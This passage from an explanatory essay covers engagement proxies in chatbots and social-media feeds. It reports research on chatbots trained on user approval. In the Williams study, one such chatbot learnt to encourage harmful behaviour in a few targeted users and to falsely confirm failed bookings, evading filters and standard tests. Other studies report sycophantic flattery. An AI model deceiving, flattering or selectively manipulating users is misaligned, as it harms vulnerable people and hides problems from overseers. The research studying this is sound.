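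Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the engineers trained a model to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In a live test, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The model that predicted hearts also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing them.

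The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. With too much training, the chatbot started ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to close a conversation warmly, so saying goodbye is an easy way to get one. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The link between hearts and retention was observed in a chatbot that hadn't been trained to collect hearts, and there is little reason to expect that a heart prompted by a stock farewell will bring anyone back.

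### Bad advice for the users who reward it

An average across all users can hide harm to a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to avoid harmful replies, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models.

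In one setting, users discussed personal problems such as drug use. Some "gameable" users approved when the chatbot encouraged their harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learnt to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. It identified gameable users from background details about each user. These details often suggested that a gameable user was gullible or overdependent, but the result held even when they didn't.

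A group this small is enough because the chatbot can answer each person differently. For example, sensible advice might get a thumbs-up from 90% of ordinary users and 20% of gameable ones, while encouragement might get one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones.

| Policy | Approval if 2% of users are gameable |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 88.6% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
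| Encouragement for gameable users only | 90.0% |

Giving bad advice to every user would sharply lower the company's ratings, but giving it only to targeted users raises them by 1.4 points, which would look like a modest improvement in a live test.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learnt to tell them that the booking had gone through. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learnt to talk people out of booking instead, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the changes in behaviour.

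Williams and colleagues decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such replies. It does show that the problem can arise without the long-horizon incentive, because the model was trained to optimise only one or two replies ahead. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and didn't produce much more harm.

### What flattering replies do to people

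Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the largest effects on people's judgement, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 chatbot models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

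They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Each person got replies that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done in a conflict. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers on seven-point scales were after endorsement than after disapproval.

| Conflict | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with the tone of the reply varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
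| Imagined, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| The participant's own, discussed in a live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more, and in two of the experiments were 13% more willing to use it again. Warning them may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used the same measures of judgement and found that labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on them.

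The experiments had no group that received a neutral reply or no reply. The difference between the effects of flattering and disapproving replies could therefore come partly from disapproval making people more contrite, so it is hard to tell whether a flattering chatbot is worse than no chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group with no chatbot, and their result was more reassuring. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest. They first said which way they were leaning, and for some decisions they then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had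 predicted that it would push them further apart.

This is likely because the other 38% of considerations still gave people something new to think about. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate. When the researchers told it to be more sycophantic, people with opposite leanings converged less, but they ended up no further apart than people who had no chatbot.

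In both studies, extra flattery kept people closer to where they started. The results differ on whether people like it, with participants in the decision study finding the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. People may enjoy some agreement but get tired of too much, in which case approval ratings would push a company towards moderate flattery. The subject probably matters too, because someone choosing investments wants to make money, while someone describing a row with their sister may mostly want to hear that they were right.

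Evidence on politics is thinner. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, and PsyPost quotes the researchers' warning about AI "echo chambers". But Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, while chatbots deliberately made sycophantic or disagreeable sometimes did.

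### A return within six hours

Companies can also count return visits instead of using ratings. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta predicts whether a new version of a chatbot will increase engagement. A live test takes a week, and Meta has more candidate versions than test slots. Its engineers therefore trained a model to predict from a conversation whether the user would start another session within six hours. They combined the model's score with three other features to forecast the result of the week-long test.

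They checked the forecasts against 113 comparisons from later experiments. The six-hour score alone was confidently wrong about the direction in 31 of them, and the combined forecast never was. All 31 compared a more capable model with a less capable one. The engineers don't explain why the score failed there. One possibility is that people come back quickly after a bad answer. The engineers acknowledge that the six-hour score can't distinguish those returns from ones that follow a useful answer.

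The paper also states that "the optimization target is not user welfare" and that a system tuned to that target could reward needlessly long interactions. Meta uses the forecast to choose which versions to test, and bases launch decisions on live experiments and human review. This is a sensible precaution, but the live experiments in the study also measured engagement. As with the hospital software, forecasting the proxy accurately doesn't ensure that people benefit.

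### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Many people worry that a chatbot could slowly change its users' politics without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with a chatbot they built. American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

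One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of those two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
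|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that support (points) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the hidden persuasion, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Being in this group raised the chance of getting at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of being in the group, 0.034 standard deviations, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people who got such a message, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The persuasive messages were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared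 with 212 in the open one.

The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because people answered the questions straight after it, while a hidden message might have come weeks earlier. The effect of hidden persuasion was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for it in the last day, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the last week. These groups weren't randomly chosen, but the pattern suggests that the effect fades quickly. Weekly surveys also showed no build-up, as one would expect if little of each shift lasts until the next week.

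People who got the hidden persuasion also became slightly suspicious. They were more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, although they used it just as much during the study. A company could have more influence by training the model to persuade or having it argue more forcefully, but that would be easier to notice. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues.

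The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a company could change its users' minds with a few hidden instructions to its chatbot. It has less bearing on training for approval, because its chatbot disagreed with people, and one trained on their approval would tend to agree. Testing whether months of agreement harden people's views would take an experiment of the same length that compared a flattering chatbot with a frank one.

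### Writing the content as well as selecting it

A feed that rewards flattery or anger depends on people to write the posts. A chatbot writes the flattery itself and can tailor it to one user's situation, such as a private quarrel. Political parties and publishers took months to adapt to Facebook's points system, but a chatbot's replies change for everyone as soon as the company installs a new model.

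Chatbots are easier to test in one respect, because a test group gets the changed replies immediately, whereas Facebook's small tests missed how publishers would adapt. OpenAI's test users were already using the flattering model, so a direct measure of sycophancy could have caught the problem.

Chatbot users also have more control over the subject than feed users do. A feed can show a political post to someone who came for bicycle repairs, whereas chatbot users usually choose the topic themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, when only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. It may therefore be more important to look for influence in personal advice than in politics, since people bring personal problems to the chatbot themselves.

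Outsiders can't see users' private conversations with a chatbot, but they can send it the same questions before and after an update and compare the replies. That should reveal a general slant or a general rise in flattery. To find targeting like that in the simulated therapy sessions, they would also have to pose as the users who reward it.

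## Feeds ranked by something other than engagement

YouTube and Facebook responded to faulty proxies by adding others and adjusting the weights, but kept engagement in the formula. Researchers have built feeds that rank posts by users' values, by descriptions of what people want, or by how the posts are likely to affect the way political opponents feel about each other. These measures are proxies too, and they can fail in many of the same ways as clicks and comments.

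### Ranking by a person's values

Since X's feed favours posts that conflict with users' values, one possible remedy is to let people rank posts by those values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a system that does this with Schwartz's list of 19 values. The language model GPT-4o gives each post a number from 0 to 6 for how strongly it supports each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system computes

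score = Σ (weight of value × strength of value in the post)

Suppose a man sets caring to 1, wealth to −1 and everything else to 0. A post about a neighbour who mends children's bicycles for free gets 5 for caring and 0 for wealth, so it scores 5. A post about a millionaire's gift to a hospital gets 5 for caring and 4 for wealth, so it scores 1.

The scale gives a 0 both to posts that contradict a value and to posts that have nothing to do with it. Someone who gives tolerance the highest weight therefore can't rank a bigoted post below a weather forecast.

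People also disagree about which values a post expresses. On 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled, GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, while a single person's ratings differed from the average of the others by 1.07 points. The model is about as good as a single human judge, but a typical error of one point on a seven-point scale will often change the order of posts.

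Two experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by values. In the first, 141 X users completed a questionnaire about their values and saw two versions of their own feed side by side. One kept X's order, and the other put posts expressing one of the person's strongest values at the top. They picked the feed with more of that value 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people used sliders to set the weight given to each value. They recognised the resulting feed 73% of the time if they had adjusted one value, and 62% of the time if they had adjusted more than one.

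The system does roughly what users tell it to, but the experiments didn't test whether people preferred the result. Someone could correctly identify a feed as full of caring posts and still find it dull. Each experiment also lasted only one session. Among 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the correlation between their settings and their questionnaire answers averaged only 0.39, which suggests that people don't simply want a feed to reflect what they value in life.

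### Building a feed through an interview

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 Americans to describe, in their own words, a feed they wanted for some purpose, such as following sport. Half of them then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, the topics it should include and the tone they liked. The other half got written instructions covering the same points and wrote a second description. For each description, a system filtered and ranked up to 20,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds.

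Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on their interview, 29% preferred the one based on their first description and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and 50% of those in the other. The written instructions made no clear difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first.

The interview helped people who had left out something important. One participant had asked for scores and trade rumours from "different sports" and got a feed mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues mattered, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, and much preferred the resulting feed.

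People may have preferred the interview feeds partly because they had just put effort into them and could probably guess which feed was which. The study also compared each interview feed with the person's own first attempt, so it doesn't show whether anyone would choose an interview feed over TikTok's or X's.

Some participants found the interview feeds repetitive. People sometimes answered questions they had no strong feelings about, and the system treated their answers as real preferences. One Star Wars fan got fewer Star Wars posts after the interview because their other answers had diluted the main request.

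Popowski and colleagues also point out that people partly form their preferences during the interview. Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. The interview may still help people work out what they want, but the result is not an independent record of their tastes, as with displayed film ratings.

The method is slow; the language model took several minutes to rate the posts. A written description goes out of date unless the person revises it. People could also use the method to exclude their political opponents, as happened when Milli and colleagues sorted posts by stated preference.

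### Training on survey answers

A survey about a single post takes people much less effort than an interview. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that led to the review by Cunningham and colleagues already used such surveys. Platforms usually show them to a random sample of users, whereas a small fraction of users supplies most of the likes and comments. Surveys can also distinguish between people's reasons for liking a post. Someone who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress, and the like alone doesn't show which.

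In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook changed its ranking of political content to include a prediction of whether users would say a post was "worth your time". Views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Several people at the workshop said it is hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world.

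A company can try out questions on users until it finds one whose answers match what it already wants to demote. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may be a good idea, but a question chosen this way makes the company's judgement look like the users' preference.

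Companies would adopt surveys more readily if surveys increased user retention. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though this depended on the survey question and how they measured retention. The review's abstract says that surveys can increase retention, but its section on the subject says there is no clear public evidence of this. A correlation could also arise because people who already enjoy a service give higher ratings and return more often.

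### Moving hostile posts up or down

A feed can satisfy all its users and still make them dislike each other. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) therefore ranked posts by their likely effect on political hostility. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

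1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension in the summer of 2024 that intercepted their For You feed. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts that expressed at least four. About a tenth of the posts people saw before the intervention met this standard.

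The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. After three days without changes, they spent a week moving flagged posts down the feed for one group and inserting extra flagged posts for another. The table shows how each group differed from its control group. Warmth and emotions are on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Flagged posts moved down | Flagged posts added |
|---|---|---|
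| Exposure to flagged posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years' increase in affective polarisation in the United States. The change is still small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the answers given afterwards only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17). The effects on emotions had disappeared by the final survey. Nobody checked whether the change in warmth lasted, although a platform could keep the new ranking in place.

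Adding about a quarter more flagged posts cooled people's feelings about as much as removing nine-tenths of the flagged posts warmed them. One reason the smaller change had a similar effect may be that the added posts came from other participants' feeds and always matched the person's own politics. The estimates are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion, but they are another reason not to assume that removing posts reverses the effect of adding them.

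Showing people fewer hostile posts seems to have little effect on engagement. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in time spent or likes. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the version in *Science* found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they responded slightly more often to the posts they did see. In the 2024 data, flagged posts got no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts got more than non-political ones, so ranking by engagement might promote hostility mainly by promoting politics.

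The proxy could wrongly flag legitimate arguments. Someone who urges their party to reject a compromise and gives angry reasons for distrusting the other side may express several of the eight attitudes without being a threat to democracy. Requiring four of them reduces this risk, but whoever writes the list still has a lot of influence over political speech.

### Approval across political divides

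Another approach, called *bridging-based ranking*, promotes posts that people on both sides of a divide like. Suppose an attack on a politician gets 100 likes from the left and 2 from the right, while a report on flood repairs gets 30 and 25. Adding up the likes puts the attack first, with 102 against 55, but counting only the smaller number for each post puts the report first, with 25 against 2.

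Cunningham and colleagues describe an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than those with a uniform one. X uses a similar principle to choose among the notes that users write to correct posts or add context to them.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested this idea alongside others. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the feeds of volunteers on Facebook, X and Reddit. The 9,386 people in the analysis either kept the normal ranking or got one of five alternatives:

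- posts and comments showing qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning moved up
- the same, with insults and moral outrage moved down
- political posts replaced with ones that challenge stereotypes about the parties
- political and social posts replaced with ones that both average Republicans and average Democrats should find valuable
- extra news from 95 credible and politically varied sources

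Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Only two alternatives had a significant effect on their own: adding news (−0.044) and promoting constructive posts while demoting insults (−0.042). Ranking by approval from both parties did not, though the experiment was too small to show that any alternative was better than another.

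That ranking also used a language model to predict what an average Republican and an average Democrat would think, rather than measuring real approval. The result is therefore weak evidence about a system that uses the reactions of actual people from both parties.

The claim in the paper's title, that polarisation can be reduced "without Sacrificing Engagement", is only partly right. Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. People also rated their experience slightly worse. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives the drop as 0.038 standard deviations and suggests that reading more about the other side may just be depressing. If so, a platform that judged the change by satisfaction surveys might reject it.

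The effect could be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because the extension didn't work on phones and the experiment couldn't give creators a reason to write different posts. But creators might learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards, for example by adding polite phrases to the same attacks.

Approval from both sides is a poor proxy for importance. A photograph of a puppy offends nobody, but a campaign for the rights of a small minority may irritate most people in both parties. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with a different method, which reduces the influence of people who post constantly and makes toxic posts less likely to appear. Over two months, it cut exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform. The method may help with the problem D'Ignazi and colleagues found, in which the most active readers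 on each side shape what everyone else on that side sees.

### User controls and the off switch

Platforms could leave these choices to users. In December 2025, for instance, Instagram introduced a control that shows people the topics it has inferred they like in Reels, its short videos, and lets them change the list. Users could then correct a wrong inference without waiting for months of new behaviour to change it.

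Few people use such controls. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at most a few percent of users change anything beyond whom they follow. Making a control easier to find raised its use as much as tenfold on one platform. The default matters even more. According to a 2021 Meta document, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts on posts, but when Meta hid them by default, 35% left them hidden.

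User controls can help even people who never use them, because platforms can learn from the few who do. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on signals such as clicks on the "X" that hides a post. Using its predictions in the ranking improved answers to the "worth your time" question by 3.3% and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%. Organised groups can report or hide their opponents' posts to push them down the ranking, so some platforms limit how much these signals count.

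The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

The first duty is of limited use on its own. Users who see "comments" in a list of parameters still can't tell whether a comment counts as much as one like or thirty. The second duty is stronger, but the law doesn't specify what should replace profiling. A list of the most popular videos in a country would qualify, even though it is still ranked by engagement.

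In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed without profiling, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning them to the default. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, over the platform's verification badges, advertising archive and treatment of researchers, not its ranking. In February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, partly because of its highly personalised recommendations.

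The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that switching off a feed's algorithm helps less once it has influenced whom a person follows. The switch would do more for someone who used it from their first day. For everyone else, a platform could list the accounts they found through recommendations and ask which ones they want to keep. No experiment seems to have tested this.

Switching off a feed's ranking can also remove the measures of quality that the ranking uses. In Meta's 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

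### Reasons to keep engagement in the mix

These results don't show that a platform should ignore engagement. The value rankings and the hostile-post experiment rearranged posts that X had already selected, largely by predicted engagement. The interview feeds used no engagement data, and some participants got rather inane posts, though this was partly because there were few posts to choose from.

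Engagement data are also plentiful and immediate, and they contain information about what people want. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others, according to figures in the review by Cunningham and colleagues. Staff at the workshop thought that actions requiring more effort or intention, such as bookmarking a post or following its author, were generally better signs that someone would keep using a service. A company could give these actions more weight, although people can also put effort into insults, as they did in some of the long comments that earned points on Facebook.

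The volume of data gives some protection against fraud, because a few hundred fake accounts can't do much to a signal from millions of people. It gives less protection against producers who attract real engagement with worthless material. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native Americans. They mainly reposted material that had already done well. Random surveys are harder to exploit this way because producers can't choose who answers them.

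The simplest compromise is to add a predicted survey answer to the engagement score. In the first section's example, with a reply weight of 5, the cycle-lane quarrel scored 0.029 and the wheel-repair video 0.015. Suppose that users who answer a survey rate posts from −1 to 1, and that the average would be −0.2 for the quarrel and 0.4 for the repair video. If the survey has weight w, the repair video ranks first when

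0.015 + 0.4w > 0.029 − 0.2w

which happens when w is above about 0.023.

This assumes that the platform knows the averages. If a model's predictions have a correlation of only 0.2 with real answers, they should have about a fifth of the spread of those answers. If it predicts −0.04 and 0.08, w has to be above about 0.12 to change the order. Raising the weight that far also makes the model's mistakes count five times as much, so improving the predictions would help more than raising the weight.

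The company also needs a way to choose w. If it picks the value that produces the most engagement in a two-week test, that value will probably be too low, since the benefit may take much longer to appear, as it did in Facebook's clickbait experiment.
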